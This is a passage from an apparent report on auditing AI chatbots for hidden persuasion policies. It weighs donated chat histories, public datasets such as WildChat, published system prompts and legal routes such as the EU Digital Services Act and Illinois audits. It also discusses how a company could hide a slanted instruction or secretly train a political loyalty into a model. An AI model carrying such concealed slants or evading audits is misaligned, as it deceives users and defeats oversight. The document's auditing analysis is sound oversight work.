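Donors also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 people donated their chats with characters on Character.AI. People were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, confided in them more or were single, and less likely if they used them more intensively or reported higher well-being. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but such a correction works only for measured traits. Other samples are skewed by design, such as the Stanford study's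 sample of people whom chatbots had harmed.

Suppose that a hidden policy affects 0.5% of users. If 767 donors were a random sample, the chance of missing everyone affected would be

0.995⁷⁶⁷ ≈ 2%

If affected users were half as likely to donate as others, they would make up only about 0.25% of donors, and the chance would rise to about 15%. Even a lucky sample would contain only a handful of affected people, probably too few for an auditor to notice that their answers had something in common.

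Donations are more promising when auditors know which group to recruit. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. A similar project could look for a policy aimed at one country outside the US, which a sample of Americans would not reveal.

### Public collections

WildChat, the best-known public collection, contained about a million conversations when its creators released it in full in 2024. They had offered free use of OpenAI's models on their own website in return for permission to publish the chats. Anyone can search the collection, and an independent researcher can check the results, which is rarely possible with donated histories.

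WildChat's users reached the models through a website that used OpenAI's API, not through the ChatGPT app, so their conversations don't reflect the app's system prompt or memory. Auditors might therefore use WildChat to find a slant in a model's weights, but not one that OpenAI added through the app's instructions. The dataset is more useful as a record of how older models answered.

### What a published prompt can settle

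A published system prompt can provide the most direct evidence. If it contains an instruction to favor a party, auditors don't need statistics to show that the instruction exists. They can also run the model with and without the instruction to measure its effect, much as The New York Times did with the prompts xAI published for Grok.

A prompt without such an instruction is much weaker evidence, because a tilt can also come from training. GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins even though it never had the "Nerdy" prompt. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is complete, in use and given to every user. A company could publish the real prompt for most users and add an unpublished paragraph for people in one country.

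An auditor might try to check a prompt by giving it to the model through the API and comparing the answers with the app's. Wang and colleagues did this for five models, using publicly circulating prompts. Adding a prompt made the API's answers less consistent, closer to the app's level. When the researchers repeated a question, two answers agreed on average 97.2% of the time in the API without the prompt, 95.4% in the API with it, and 94.8% in the app.

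However, the prompts barely affected the gap in accuracy, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because tests on which the app did better don't cancel those on which it did worse.) The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the app differs from the API in other ways that outsiders can't see. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a company is concealing an instruction. A match wouldn't rule one out, since the instruction might affect only a topic that the auditor didn't test. Somebody with access to the company's servers could find out by comparing the published text with what the model receives.

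### Legal rights and voluntary promises

Four measures might give someone that kind of access. The table shows how they stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Who would see the evidence | Does it cover covert persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT has to comply around the end of the year | Researchers approved by a regulator | Probably, if it threatens elections, public debate or consumers |
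| US federal procurement rules | President Trump ordered them in July 2025 | Government agencies | Only political slant, in models the government buys |
| White House accord | Companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31 | Auditors chosen by the companies | The accord doesn't name it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Auditors chosen by the companies | No, it concerns catastrophic risks |

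The Digital Services Act is the most promising route for independent researchers. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first generative AI service in this tier. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the compliance deadline at the end of December, while the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts it in January 2027.

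Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a designated company's internal data. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request. The research must concern "systemic risks," which under Article 34 include harm to elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights such as consumer protection. A hidden political policy would fit this definition well, and secretly sponsored recommendations might too.

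Nobody yet knows how far this right will apply to private conversations. The Act defines a search engine as a service for searching, in principle, all websites, so it could be disputed whether the right covers chats in which ChatGPT never searches the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the lawyers Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that many questions will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. Article 40 also gives researchers access to public data, but this is more useful for studying Grok's replies on X than for studying private chats.

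American procurement rules come closest to describing a hidden policy because they address both intent and concealment. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended buying only from developers whose language models are free of "top-down ideological bias," and President Trump signed an executive order on this the same day. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

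But the order covers only models that federal agencies buy, and a company may give the public a version with different instructions. Developers can show that they comply by disclosing system prompts or test results to the agency, not to outside researchers. The order doesn't deal with product promotion. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so a company could satisfy the government while users on the left still considered its assistant slanted.

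Under the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work as intended. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the areas these controls should cover: cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The accord also mentions monitoring models' "alignment," and its list begins with "areas like," so an auditor could examine covert persuasion if the company agreed, though nothing obliges it to.

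The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by December 31, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is sound, even though Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards. An auditor who helped design a company's controls could hardly judge them impartially.

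Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models will have to pay for an independent audit every year if their annual revenue is more than $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer is complying with the law, which mainly requires it to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it.

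According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the plan has to describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorized changes. That might help prevent an employee from secretly training a political loyalty into a model. It wouldn't cover an altered system prompt like Grok's, which didn't change the weights.

### The dispute over wider access

The best argument for giving outsiders more access is that their current sources can't show what caused a change. As Wang and colleagues point out, researchers who can't alter one part of a service at a time can't tell whether a change came from a new model, revised instructions or something else. The old version may also be gone by the time outsiders become suspicious. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through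 secure repositories.

Privacy is the most serious objection. A user who lets a company store a conversation hasn't agreed to let researchers read it, and even a willing donor can't consent for the relatives and colleagues mentioned in a chat. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used a program that removed names and email addresses on the donor's own computer before upload, but a distinctive story can still identify someone. Systems such as Clio and Urania reduce the risk by reporting only on groups, but they miss policies aimed at a few people.

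Privacy is a much weaker objection to giving auditors the company's own records. Old system prompts, descriptions of what training rewarded, and contracts with advertisers need not contain users' conversations. They are also better evidence of the company's intent than any number of chats.

Companies can object to sharing these records to protect security and trade secrets. A full system prompt might help people get around an assistant's safeguards, and competitors would like to know how a successful model was trained. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or confidential information, but it has to propose another way to provide suitable data. Illinois lawmakers amended their bill after Anthropic and others raised concerns, clarifying auditors' qualifications and adding procedures for protecting proprietary information,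 according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

These arguments justify keeping some records from the public, but not from every independent auditor. If a company removes sensitive lines from a published prompt, for example, an auditor bound by confidentiality could read them and confirm that none favors a party or an advertiser. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Desai therefore wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they left out. Stating omissions matters most for covert persuasion, because an auditor could truthfully report that all of a company's controls work even if none was designed to detect such persuasion.
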